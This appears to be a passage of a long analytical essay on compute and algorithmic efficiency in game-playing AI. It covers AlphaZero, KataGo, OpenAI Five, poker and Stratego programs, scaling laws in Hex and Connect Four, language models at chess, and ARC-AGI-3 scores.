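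The timing is also uncertain. Tian and colleagues say that AlphaZero caught up in eight hours. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts the whole run at 41 TPU-years on 5,000 TPUs, or about three days. At that rate, 390,000 steps would take about 40 hours. If eight hours is right, AlphaZero needed only a ninth of its run, and the saving over the three-day AlphaGo Zero was about threefold. The true saving could therefore be anywhere from none to threefold, and halving the number of simulations might account for much of it.

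### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In its first chess match with Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. Critics, including the Stockfish developer Tord Romstad, objected that Stockfish had only 1 GB of memory for storing positions, and that the fixed time of one minute per move kept it from spending longer on difficult positions.

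DeepMind dealt with both complaints in a second match of 1,000 games, which it published in 2018. Stockfish now had 32 GB of memory and a normal tournament clock. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The first result implies that AlphaZero led by 100 Elo points and the second by only 52, so the conditions of the first match may have exaggerated its advantage.

Different settings could not have given AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 equal hardware, because AlphaZero's large network relied on chips that Stockfish 8 could not use. Even with equal hardware, the match would not measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency, because Stockfish 8 had no training run comparable with AlphaZero's.

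### ELF OpenGo and KataGo

DeepMind released neither AlphaZero's code nor its trained networks, so Tian and colleagues at Facebook rebuilt the program as ELF OpenGo. They used 2,000 GPUs to play about 20 million games and 8 more to train the network. They give the training time as 9 days in their introduction and about 16 days in their description of the run. Wu counts 13 to 14 days, which fits the longer figure because the final network was taken from 86% of the way through the run.

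An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The program had 50 seconds a move on a single GPU, while the professionals had no time limit. It also won 980 games and lost 18 against Leela Zero, a volunteer project that was then the strongest open-source Go program. The early version came from an experimental run that nobody can reproduce, but Tian and colleagues rate their final network about 150 points higher.

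ELF OpenGo showed that researchers outside DeepMind could repeat its result, but it did not show that they could do so with less compute. It used the same network size and the same number of simulations per move as the three-day AlphaGo Zero run, and about four times as many games.

The large saving came with KataGo, which David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street trained in 19 days on at most 28 GPUs.

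| System | Training hardware | Time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | about 3 days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | up to 28 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

Wu claims that training KataGo took about one-fiftieth of the compute used for ELF OpenGo. Both programs used the same type of GPU, so their GPU-years can be compared fairly, and ELF OpenGo used 53 times as many. A separate estimate based on the number and size of network runs also gives a ratio of about 50.

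KataGo and ELF OpenGo were close in strength. When each program ran 1,600 simulations a move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games, a lead of 69 Elo points. In two more 400-game matches, with equal time on the same GPU, it won 246 and 254 games. Tian and colleagues found that doubling ELF OpenGo's search added about 200 Elo points, so a 69-point lead is worth roughly a quarter more search. KataGo's training also covered several rule sets and board sizes, which the matches did not test. The claim that KataGo matched ELF OpenGo with less compute is therefore well supported.

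### What made KataGo cheaper

Wu ran ablations, which are training runs that each leave out one component, and measured how much longer training took to reach the same rating without it.

| Change | How it works | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varying the search | KataGo searches a quarter of its moves thoroughly and the rest quickly, and learns only from the thorough searches | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration | The search has to try some unusual moves, and the training data then leave out most of the visits to bad ones | 1.25 |
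| Global pooling | Some layers of the network receive a summary of the whole board, not just neighbouring points | 1.60 |
| Predicting the reply | The network also predicts the opponent's next move | 1.30 |
| Predicting territory and score | The network also predicts who will own each point and by how much the winner will win | 1.65 |
| Go-specific help | The input marks features such as ladders, and some rules speed up the end of the game | 1.55 |

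Varying how thoroughly the system searches resolves a conflict between teaching the network which moves are good and teaching it who will win. Each game provides many examples of good moves but only one result. Quick searches produce more games, and so more results to learn from, while thorough searches provide better examples of moves.

Predicting territory helps for a related reason. When a program loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the network can learn where the mistake was from a record of who owned each point, but not from the result alone. It therefore needs fewer games to correct the error.

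Ladders are a tactic in which one player chases a group of stones across the board. Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo learned them slowly and never fully mastered them, which may be one reason marking ladders in KataGo's input helped.

The six factors multiply to about 9.1, far short of 50. Wu thinks the product understates their effect, because the ablations lasted only about two days and several of the changes became more useful as training went on. He attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

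The settings of the two main runs suggest another cause. KataGo played 4.2 million games, 4.8 times fewer than ELF OpenGo. For most of the run, its mix of thorough and quick searches averaged about 400 simulations a move, a quarter of ELF OpenGo's 1,600. Wu also takes 20% off ELF OpenGo's total because it could reuse some evaluations:

4.8 × 4 × 0.8 ≈ 15

Much of the remaining factor of about 3 probably came from starting with a small network and enlarging it during training, as Leela Zero had done, though none of the ablations tested this. By Wu's formula, KataGo's first network took about a twenty-fourth as much compute to run as its last, and the full-size network replaced the smaller ones only after 7.5 days.

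Some of the savings would not carry over to other games. In the ablations, the Go-specific features and the predictions of territory and score together account for a factor of about 2.6, and the four general techniques account for the remaining factor of about 3.6. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) provides some evidence that the general techniques are useful elsewhere. Forced exploration and varying the search both helped another variant of AlphaZero learn faster.

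The reduction in compute from AlphaGo Zero to KataGo is less certain. ELF OpenGo's self-play used roughly 9 × 10^22 FLOP, counted in the same way as AlphaGo Zero's games, and KataGo used about a fiftieth of that, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP. This is a little under a tenth of the three-day AlphaGo Zero run and less than a hundredth of the 40-day run. But nobody outside DeepMind could play KataGo against either version, so it is unclear which it matched. If the three-day version was about as strong as ELF OpenGo, a 10- to 15-fold reduction from that version seems plausible.

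### OpenAI Five and Rerun

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. OpenAI then trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five and 150 for Rerun, about a fifth as much.

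Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. It must have passed OpenAI Five's level before its own training ended, so it reached that level with somewhat less than a fifth of the compute.

Rerun started with the final version of the game, network design and settings used for OpenAI Five, and it used no new learning algorithm. OpenAI Five had trained for 180 days spread over ten months, while the game's publisher released new versions and OpenAI changed the network and its inputs. To avoid starting again after each change, OpenAI transferred the trained network into the new design, a procedure it called surgery and performed more than 20 times.

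Most of the saving therefore came from knowing the final design in advance. Berner and colleagues say they could not have trained Rerun first, because its design depended on lessons from OpenAI Five. Counting the compute from both runs toward Rerun brings its total to 920 petaflop/s-days, which is more than OpenAI Five used.

Repeated surgery may also have limited how good OpenAI Five could become. Its strength levelled off below Rerun's, and Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. This part of the saving is more like a gain from better method, because it came from training one design from start to finish.

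OpenAI Five probably also used extra compute to finish sooner. Berner and colleagues tested how much faster a program learned when each training step used more data. In early training, eight times as much data per step made it learn only about 2.5 times as fast:

8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times the compute for the same strength

Rerun used the larger amount, and OpenAI Five at times used three times as much. The penalty seemed to shrink as the programs got stronger, so a factor of 3.2 is probably too high for a whole run. Still, a team willing to train for longer could have trained either program with less compute. The same may be true of projects such as ELF OpenGo, which used thousands of chips for about two weeks.

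### Poker: searching only the current situation

Texas hold'em poker has too many situations for a program to work out a detailed strategy for all of them in advance. Libratus, which beat four top professionals in the two-player game in January 2017, started with a rough strategy for the whole game. During play, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the part of the game that the current hand had reached, which saved it a great deal of work on situations that never came up.

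Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, reduced the computation further. It usually looked only a few moves ahead, whereas Libratus calculated to the end of the hand. Pluribus then assumed that each player could choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand. Without that assumption, it might choose a strategy that works only if its opponents never adapt.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built both programs, reported that training Pluribus took 12,400 processor-core hours, which would cost about $144 at cloud prices. Libratus used millions of core hours on a supercomputer. This difference is not an algorithmic efficiency gain as defined above, because the two programs played different games. They were also tested over different numbers of hands, 120,000 for Libratus and 10,000 for Pluribus. Pluribus played six-player poker, which is arguably the harder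 game, so it probably did need less compute for the same strength, but how much less is unknown.

### DeepNash and Ataraxos in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports over 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The search methods that succeeded in poker take all the hidden possibilities into account, so they would need an impossible amount of computation in Stratego.

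DeepMind's program DeepNash played Stratego without search. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained a network entirely by self-play and let it choose moves directly. The main difficulty was that when players hide information, ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies without settling on one, as in rock-paper-scissors. To prevent this, the training penalised the network for departing too far from a reference strategy. Once the network's strategy stabilised, it became the new reference, and the process repeated.

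Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, achieved better results with far less compute. It also uses a penalty to restrain the network during self-play, but varies the penalty's strength over time. Training starts with large updates and a strong penalty, then reduces both. Ataraxos learns only from moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and improved the results. A custom GPU simulator that handles about 10 million board positions a second saved further time.

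| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3.0–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |

Sokota and colleagues estimate that Ataraxos cost about 500 times less to train than DeepNash. This figure is rough because DeepNash's training time comes from one DeepNash author's recollection. It also partly reflects better hardware, since newer GPUs do more work per dollar than the TPUs of DeepNash's time. The numbers of games and training examples don't depend on hardware. Ataraxos needed about 34 times fewer games and at least 100 times fewer examples, so most of the saving must have come from better training.

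The two programs faced very different opponents. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and came third in its rankings. Perolat and colleagues call Gravon by far the largest online platform for Stratego, but Sokota and colleagues say most players had left it by then. Gravon's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 players. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses.

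Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the system would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned extra money for each game he won or drew.

Sokota and colleagues have an interest in making DeepNash's opponents look weak, but results from two world championships support their assessment. DeepNash won 19 and lost 9 demonstration games in 2023, including a loss to Niemeijer, while Ataraxos won 38 and lost 2 in 2025. A direct match was impossible because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer works.

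Ataraxos also uses much more compute during play. Before each move, it generates likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out possible moves from them and adjusts its choice according to the results. This takes about 1.26 seconds on one H100, compared with 0.004 seconds for the network alone, which is roughly 300 times as much compute. The search raises its rating from 2,095 to 2,218.

The advantage from search is too small to explain the difference in results. Scoring 85% against Niemeijer implies a lead of about 300 Elo points. Without the 123 points from search, the expected score would still be about 74%. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo ratings are unreliable in Stratego, but they tested a version without search in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, and it beat three of the four top-ranked human players in 50-game series. Their training method was therefore a large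 improvement even without the extra compute during play.

### What the later teams inherited

Later teams also benefited from knowing what had already worked. Wu knew from AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero that self-play without human games could produce a superhuman Go program, so he could concentrate on reducing the compute required, with less risk of spending a year on a method that failed. Sokota and colleagues likewise knew that self-play alone had reached a high level in Stratego.

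Ataraxos drew less on DeepNash than Rerun did on OpenAI Five. Its method for controlling self-play comes from earlier work by Sokota and others, and it uses search, which DeepMind had ruled out for Stratego. Wu and Brown co-authored the paper that introduced its search method, so the expertise behind KataGo and the poker programs also contributed.

Other recent systems have reached superhuman strength with little compute in games where no earlier system had used a lot of it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in seven days on four GPUs to play the online strategy game Generals.io. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Like Ataraxos, it learns only from the most informative moves, which halved the compute needed for each round of training. In a conference version of the paper,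 Straka and Schmid write that they could drop several techniques used in earlier programs, including imitating human games and training against a population of opponents.

Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, runs on an ordinary home computer. But Zhang and Sandholm (2025) explain in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that it uses Stockfish's evaluation function to judge positions. Obscuro's modest hardware needs therefore don't reflect the years of work that went into Stockfish.

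Neither program has a measurable efficiency gain, because there was no earlier superhuman system in its game to compare it with. But both show that a first superhuman result does not always need a huge training run, at least once researchers have developed the methods elsewhere.

### Low-compute systems and the trend

Sevilla and colleagues excluded some poker, Hanabi and hide-and-seek systems as low-compute outliers. This is reasonable for measuring how quickly major projects increased their use of compute, but it removes some of the best evidence of how little compute certain results required. Someone who used the remaining trend to estimate the compute needed for progress would therefore overestimate it.

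Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The Ataraxos design set a new record in the two-player version with about a hundredth of the compute of the previous best system. Its Stratego training also used very little compute by 2025 standards. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Assuming a third of that speed, the whole training run used about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

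Even a complete chart would show ELF OpenGo using 50 times as much compute as KataGo, which appeared in the same month and was slightly stronger.

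## Hex and other small games: what compute buys when the method is fixed

KataGo and ELF OpenGo differ in search settings, network sizes and training targets as well as in compute, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of compute. A controlled experiment would keep the learning method fixed and vary only the compute. In full-sized Go, this would require a long series of expensive training runs, but in small games the whole series can use less compute than training one Go program. Jones's study of Hex took about 500 GPU-hours of training, roughly a twenty-fifth of KataGo's GPU time.

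### The compute frontier in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. The first to connect their own two sides wins, and draws are impossible. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots during training. Each snapshot is a separate player with a known training compute, so a single run supplies many points for the chart. Jones used the program MoHex as his reference for perfect play and set its rating to zero. A player rated −500 should win about 5 of 100 games against it.

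The compute frontier has the same shape on every board. With very little compute, the best player is no better than random. Strength then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until it reaches perfect play, where it has to stop. On the rising part:

rating ≈ 500 × log10(C / P)

Each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 500 Elo points. The compute needed for perfect play grows about sevenfold each time the board gets one cell wider, so perfect play on a 9×9 board takes 7^6, or about 118,000, times as much compute as on a 3×3 board. With training compute held constant, making the board one cell wider lowers the Elo rating by 500 × log10(7), or about 420 points.

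This regularity let Jones predict results on larger boards from experiments on smaller ones, which take less compute. He also found no amount of compute at which strength rose abruptly. A sudden jump in the record for Hex would therefore have to come from a sudden jump in compute or a change of method.

### Why doubling compute wins about two games in three

Jones summarised his result by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The Elo formula gives a slightly higher figure. Doubling compute adds 500 × log10(2), or about 151 points, and

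1 / (1 + 10^(−151/400)) ≈ 0.70

He suggested a toy model to explain the result. Each player draws random numbers, as many as it has units of compute, and whoever has the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. With n draws against m, the chance of winning is n/(n + m). Putting this into the Elo formula gives a rating difference of

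400 × log10(n/m)

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same formula holds for the best of n independent attempts at a task against the best of m, for any continuous distribution of scores. Making ten times as many attempts always adds exactly 400 points. The paper uses this as a baseline for AI agents working on open-ended programming problems. An agent that gains less than 400 points from a tenfold increase in compute would do better to restart several times and keep its best result.

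The Hex slope of 500 is steeper than the toy model's 400. The difference is small for a doubling of compute, but a thousandfold increase adds 1,500 points in Hex and only 1,200 in the model. The model also does not literally describe how AlphaZero learns. Training ten networks and keeping the best one does not give a player ten fresh chances in every game, so a slope below 400 in a board game would not mean that training was worse than luck.

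### Trading training compute for play-time compute

Jones also varied how much his programs searched during play. With ten times as much training compute, a program could play at the same strength using about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. This reduction has a limit, because a program has to run its network at least once to choose a move.

Whether more training or more search uses less total compute depends on how many games the program will play. Suppose a Hex program takes 10^15 FLOP to train and uses 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP a game. Training it with 10^16 FLOP would reduce the compute per game to 10^11 FLOP at the same strength. The additional training takes 9 × 10^15 FLOP and saves 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP a game, so it reduces total compute after about 6,400 games. For a single match, training less and searching more would use much less compute.

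Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites Jones, among others, for a more general rule that using ten times as much compute during play often has the same effect as increasing training compute by 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude. The Hex result is near the top of that range, at about 0.85 orders of magnitude, or a factor of seven. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, describe similar trades outside games, such as removing parts of a trained network, which reduces both the compute needed to run it and its performance.

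Ratings in Jones's data eventually level off as play-time compute increases, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), so the exchange rate does not mean that search always adds the same number of points. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives an example from chess. Braun trained a small AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days on eight GPUs, then tested it with different amounts of search against Stockfish 13.

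| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (network alone) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first tenfold increase in search, from 100 to 1,000, added more than three times as many points as the last one. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points either way. In the last two rows, Braun also ran several searches of the same position in parallel, which may have weakened play because parallel searches cannot use each other's unfinished results. Neither the margin of error nor the parallel searches are likely to explain such a large drop in gains.

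### Connect Four and Pentago

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports a similar experiment on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and they end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players with networks of many sizes, repeated each training run six times, and rated 1,326 players in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

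They describe strength with a number γ (gamma), which Fogelson and colleagues compare to lottery tickets. Each player holds γ tickets, and a random draw from all the tickets decides the game. The Elo rating is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

rating = 400 × log10(γ)

A straight line on a chart of Elo against the logarithm of compute therefore means that γ grows as a power of compute, with an exponent equal to the slope divided by 400. In the toy model the exponent is 1, because ten times the compute gives a player ten times as many tickets.

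| Relationship | Connect Four exponent | Pentago exponent | Elo per factor of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength against network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 | about 350 |
| Strength against training compute, at the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 | 220 |
| Best network size against training compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | |

The last row follows from the other two. If strength grows as N^0.88 with network size N and as C^0.55 with compute C, then along the frontier N must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. The best use of ten times the compute is therefore to make the network about 4.2 times larger and use the remaining factor of 2.4 to train it on more positions.

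Both lines flatten near perfect play. Neumann and Gros confirmed this by testing the players against a perfect Connect Four program and a near-perfect Pentago player that looked up its early moves in a four-terabyte database. They also found that a player kept improving well after it had stopped being the strongest available for its compute. Someone with a fixed compute budget should therefore stop training a network long before it stops improving and use the rest for a larger one.

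DeepMind may have trained AlphaGo Zero for too long with too small a network. Neumann and Gros estimate that the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far below the best size, and that networks up to 100 times larger could have played better after the same training time. They point to the long final stretch of both training runs, when strength barely rose. If they are right, AlphaGo Zero's extreme position on charts of training compute partly reflects a poor split of compute between network size and training length.

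The evidence for this is weak, as Neumann and Gros largely acknowledge. Go is a much bigger game, and DeepMind used a different type of network, which alone could account for the gap. In the simple networks that Neumann and Gros used, each learned weight is used in about one multiplication per run. AlphaGo Zero's network applies each weight at all 361 points of the board, so it does about 361 times as much arithmetic per weight. A smaller network is also faster to search with during play.

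The slope for training compute, 220 points for each factor of ten, is less than half of Jones's. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. They suggest it may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones made his larger networks both wider and deeper, while they only made theirs wider. They also left most training settings untuned and warn that better settings could change the exponents. A measured slope is therefore specific to the game and method used.

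### Games in which larger networks did worse

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) later looked for the cause of these regular gains. Zipf's law is a pattern best known from language, where a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often. The paper found that board positions in AlphaZero's games follow a similar pattern.

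The pattern arises mostly because the game branches. Suppose a player always has seven equally likely moves. The starting position occurs in every game, each of the seven positions after the first move occurs in one game in seven, and each of the 49 positions after the second move occurs in one game in 49. The eighth most common position is therefore about seven times rarer than the first, and the 57th is about 49 times rarer. Real rules and better play smooth these steps into a nearly straight line when frequency is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes.

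This could explain the steady gains if networks learn common positions first and larger networks also learn rarer ones. In Connect Four, the networks made smaller errors on common positions, even though these come early in the game and are harder to solve by calculation. Neumann and Gros also changed how randomly the finished programs chose their moves. This altered both how often positions came up and how much strength larger networks gained, which supports a link between the two. They do not yet have a complete theory that predicts the Elo slope.

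In checkers and in Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In Oware, the same program achieved higher ratings with different training settings, so these networks had not reached perfect play.

Neumann and Gros attribute the decline to the way these games end. Because players remove pieces until few are left, many different games reach the same few final positions, which become unusually common in the training data. The largest Oware networks predicted late positions better than smaller networks did, but early positions worse. During training, they first learned the early positions and then partly forgot them. Their better predictions of late positions did not make up for this, because a search can easily solve most of those positions anyway, while the opening requires good judgment.

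The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The unusual frequencies are harder to see in checkers, and removing the late positions from the Oware training data did not solve the problem. Neumann and Gros note that Go and chess usually end while many arrangements of the board are still possible, so larger networks may not have this problem in those games.

### A 2026 test on video games

Jones and the 2022 study by Neumann and Gros mostly fitted lines to results they already had. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether such a line can predict the results of larger training runs. It used a simple learning method without search on two single-player video games, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. To get Elo ratings for single-player games, the researchers had every pair of programs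 play the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win.

Lines fitted to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP had slopes of 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. For training runs of 10^19 FLOP, a hundred times the largest fitted run, the lines predicted ratings of about 1,393 and 2,267. The programs reached 1,312 and 2,186, about 80 points less in each game. At these slopes, 80 points correspond to slightly more than a factor of two in compute. The average game score was much harder to extrapolate than Elo.

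The large Craftax run scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result. It trained on 135 billion frames of the game, while the earlier record-holder trained on 4 billion. Its score was slightly below the line for its own method, although it would look like a breakthrough on a chart of scores against date. The earlier program used a different method, so the comparison does not show exactly how much of the gain came from compute.

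Craftax results were also irregular at small scale, where the larger of two networks did better at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think that the programs were replacing one skill with another at the middle budget. The programs had first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting. When a new skill replaces an old one, a larger network gains little from its extra capacity, while a smaller network can practise more for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law fits every game.

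### Measuring an outlier against the frontier

A measured frontier gives "outlier" a precise meaning on a chart of strength against compute. One reads off the strength that the old method would have reached with the new system's compute, and credits the rest of its strength to the new method. Dividing that remainder by the slope converts it into an algorithmic efficiency gain:

efficiency gain = 10^(points above the frontier / slope)

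Suppose the best Hex program on a 9×9 board has a rating of −1,000 and took 10^14 FLOP to train. A new program, Lattice, takes 10^15 FLOP and reaches −200. If ratings rise 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute, the old method would have reached −500 at 10^15 FLOP. Compute therefore accounts for 500 points of Lattice's 800-point improvement, and method accounts for the other 300. The efficiency gain is 10^(300/500), or about 4, so the old method would have needed about 4 × 10^15 FLOP to reach −200.

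If the slope were 220, as in Connect Four, the old method would have reached −780. The new method would then account for 580 points, a roughly 430-fold efficiency gain. Whether the estimated improvement between the same two programs is modest or enormous depends entirely on the slope.

The Hex slope cannot simply be applied to chess or Go. At that slope, the growth in chess programs' compute recorded by Thompson and colleagues, a factor of about 10^8, should alone have added 4,000 points. Their historical slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute implies only about 1,900. That would leave −2,100 points to credit to method, which would mean that six decades of programming had made chess programs worse. The two slopes are not interchangeable because Jones's is for training compute, while Thompson and colleagues' figures measure play-time compute.

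AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master and used roughly twice the training compute. How much of that lead came from its method depends on how many points each tenfold increase in training compute adds in Go, which is unknown. If the gain were the same as in Hex, AlphaGo Zero's method would be about 2.3 times as efficient as Master's. If it were the same as in Connect Four, the method would be about 15 times as efficient. If it were around 1,090 points, the extra compute would explain the whole lead. Measuring the gain would require training a series of otherwise identical programs on the full Go board with different amounts of compute.

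## General-purpose models at chess and in ARC-AGI-3

Each program on the compute frontiers for Hex and Connect Four was trained on only one game. Developers train frontier language models mainly on text and code, but these models can also play a game if given the position as text. Training them takes far more compute than training any game program, yet they are still much weaker at chess than ordinary chess software. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score rose from under 1% to almost 100% between March and September 2026.

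### Language models at chess

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, has ranked language models at chess in its Game Arena since 2025. OpenAI's o3 won the first event, a knockout exhibition with eight models. The ranking is based on many more games, with every model playing every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches per pair, but the organisers later told Chessdom, a chess news site, that they had run 40 or more. The models received only text and had no chess software to help them or check that their moves were legal.

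In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* described a significant improvement over the previous Gemini generation. Games between language models do not measure how far they are below chess engines, but the gap is clearly large. Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* reports that the models are still far from the level of the top engine championship and that Stockfish's rating has passed 3,700.

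Language models still make illegal moves, which competent human players almost never do. According to *ChessBench* (2026), only 8% of Claude Opus's moves were legal, rising to 73% when the prompt listed all the legal moves. This is weak evidence, since the report lists an AI system, Claude.ai, as its author. The report concludes that the models fail to keep track of the board. That would explain the 8%, but picking at random from the list would give 100% legal moves, so the errors made with the list must have another cause as well. At a 73% rate, the chance of making ten legal moves in a row would be only about 4% if errors were independent.

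Grok 4 is the easiest of these models to place on a chart of strength against training compute, because it played in the 2025 exhibition and Epoch AI has estimated its training compute, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose, for illustration, that its rating on the engines' scale is 1,500. Braun's small chess network was rated 1,658 without search. If the eight GPUs that trained Braun's network were comparable to H100s running at a third of their top speed, they used about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly a million times less than Grok 4's training.

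At the Connect Four slope of 220 points for each tenfold increase in compute, Grok 4 should be about 1,300 points above Braun's network without search, at 2,960. It would fall short by 1,460 points, so the formula for the efficiency gain gives:

10^(−1,460/220) ≈ 1/4,000,000

The formula only works if both programs spent their training compute on chess, and xAI spent almost all of Grok 4's on other things, so the result does not mean that Grok 4 learns four million times less efficiently. A fairer chart would count only the compute spent on chess, but xAI has not published that share. If it were one part in 100,000, Grok 4's chess training would have used 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

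A chess-only network from 2024 used about that much. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, describes the network, a Transformer with 270 million weights. The chess engine Stockfish evaluated every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict these evaluations, and it plays the move it rates highest.

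Each example is 79 symbols long, and the training went through the data about 2.7 times. With one multiply-and-add step per weight and symbol, the usual count gives:

270 million × 2 × 3 × 79 × 15 billion × 2.7 ≈ 5 × 10^21 FLOP

The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, but only about 2,300 against other programs. It needs no search during play because it learned from positions that Stockfish had already evaluated by searching. At 0.05 seconds per evaluation, labelling the data took about 24 years of processor time, which the FLOP count leaves out.

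Even with equal compute on chess, a language model would probably play worse than this network, because most chess text records only the move someone played, perhaps with a comment, while the chess-only network saw an evaluation of every alternative. A little specialised training can make up for a lot of general training. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on chess and found that it approached the level of much larger reasoning models.

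### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of this problem, because developers cannot train a model on a game they have never seen. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, built 135 turn-based games, all of which humans can solve. The games come without instructions or a stated goal, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games as a demonstration and bases its official scores on a semi-private set that it does not publish.

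The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a human. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each completed level:

score = (human actions / model actions)^2, up to a maximum of 1

In ARC-AGI-3, if a human needs 10 actions to finish a level, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. At launch, the human baseline was the action count of the second-best of ten first-time players.

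Squaring action efficiency in the ARC-AGI-3 score makes progress look faster than it is. A model that cuts its actions on a level from 20 to 10 becomes twice as efficient, but its score quadruples. The score also doesn't count the compute a model uses between actions, so it puts no limit on play-time compute.

The best score at the March 2026 release was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 0.25%, but ARC Prize's revised scoring in April raised this to 0.50%, the new best. These are the later results on the official harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its actions:

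| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (24 July) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 62.7% |

The first three scores come from the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, who calls GPT-5.6 "20 times better than its predecessor". The ratio is about 18, and it is that large mainly because GPT-5.5 scored almost nothing. AI Impacts omits first steps from zero from its list of discontinuities for much the same reason. The later gains of 22 and 33 percentage points are better evidence of a jump. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the model completed five public games that no model had beaten, so its gain did not come only from taking fewer actions on levels that earlier models could finish.

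### Two harnesses, two scores

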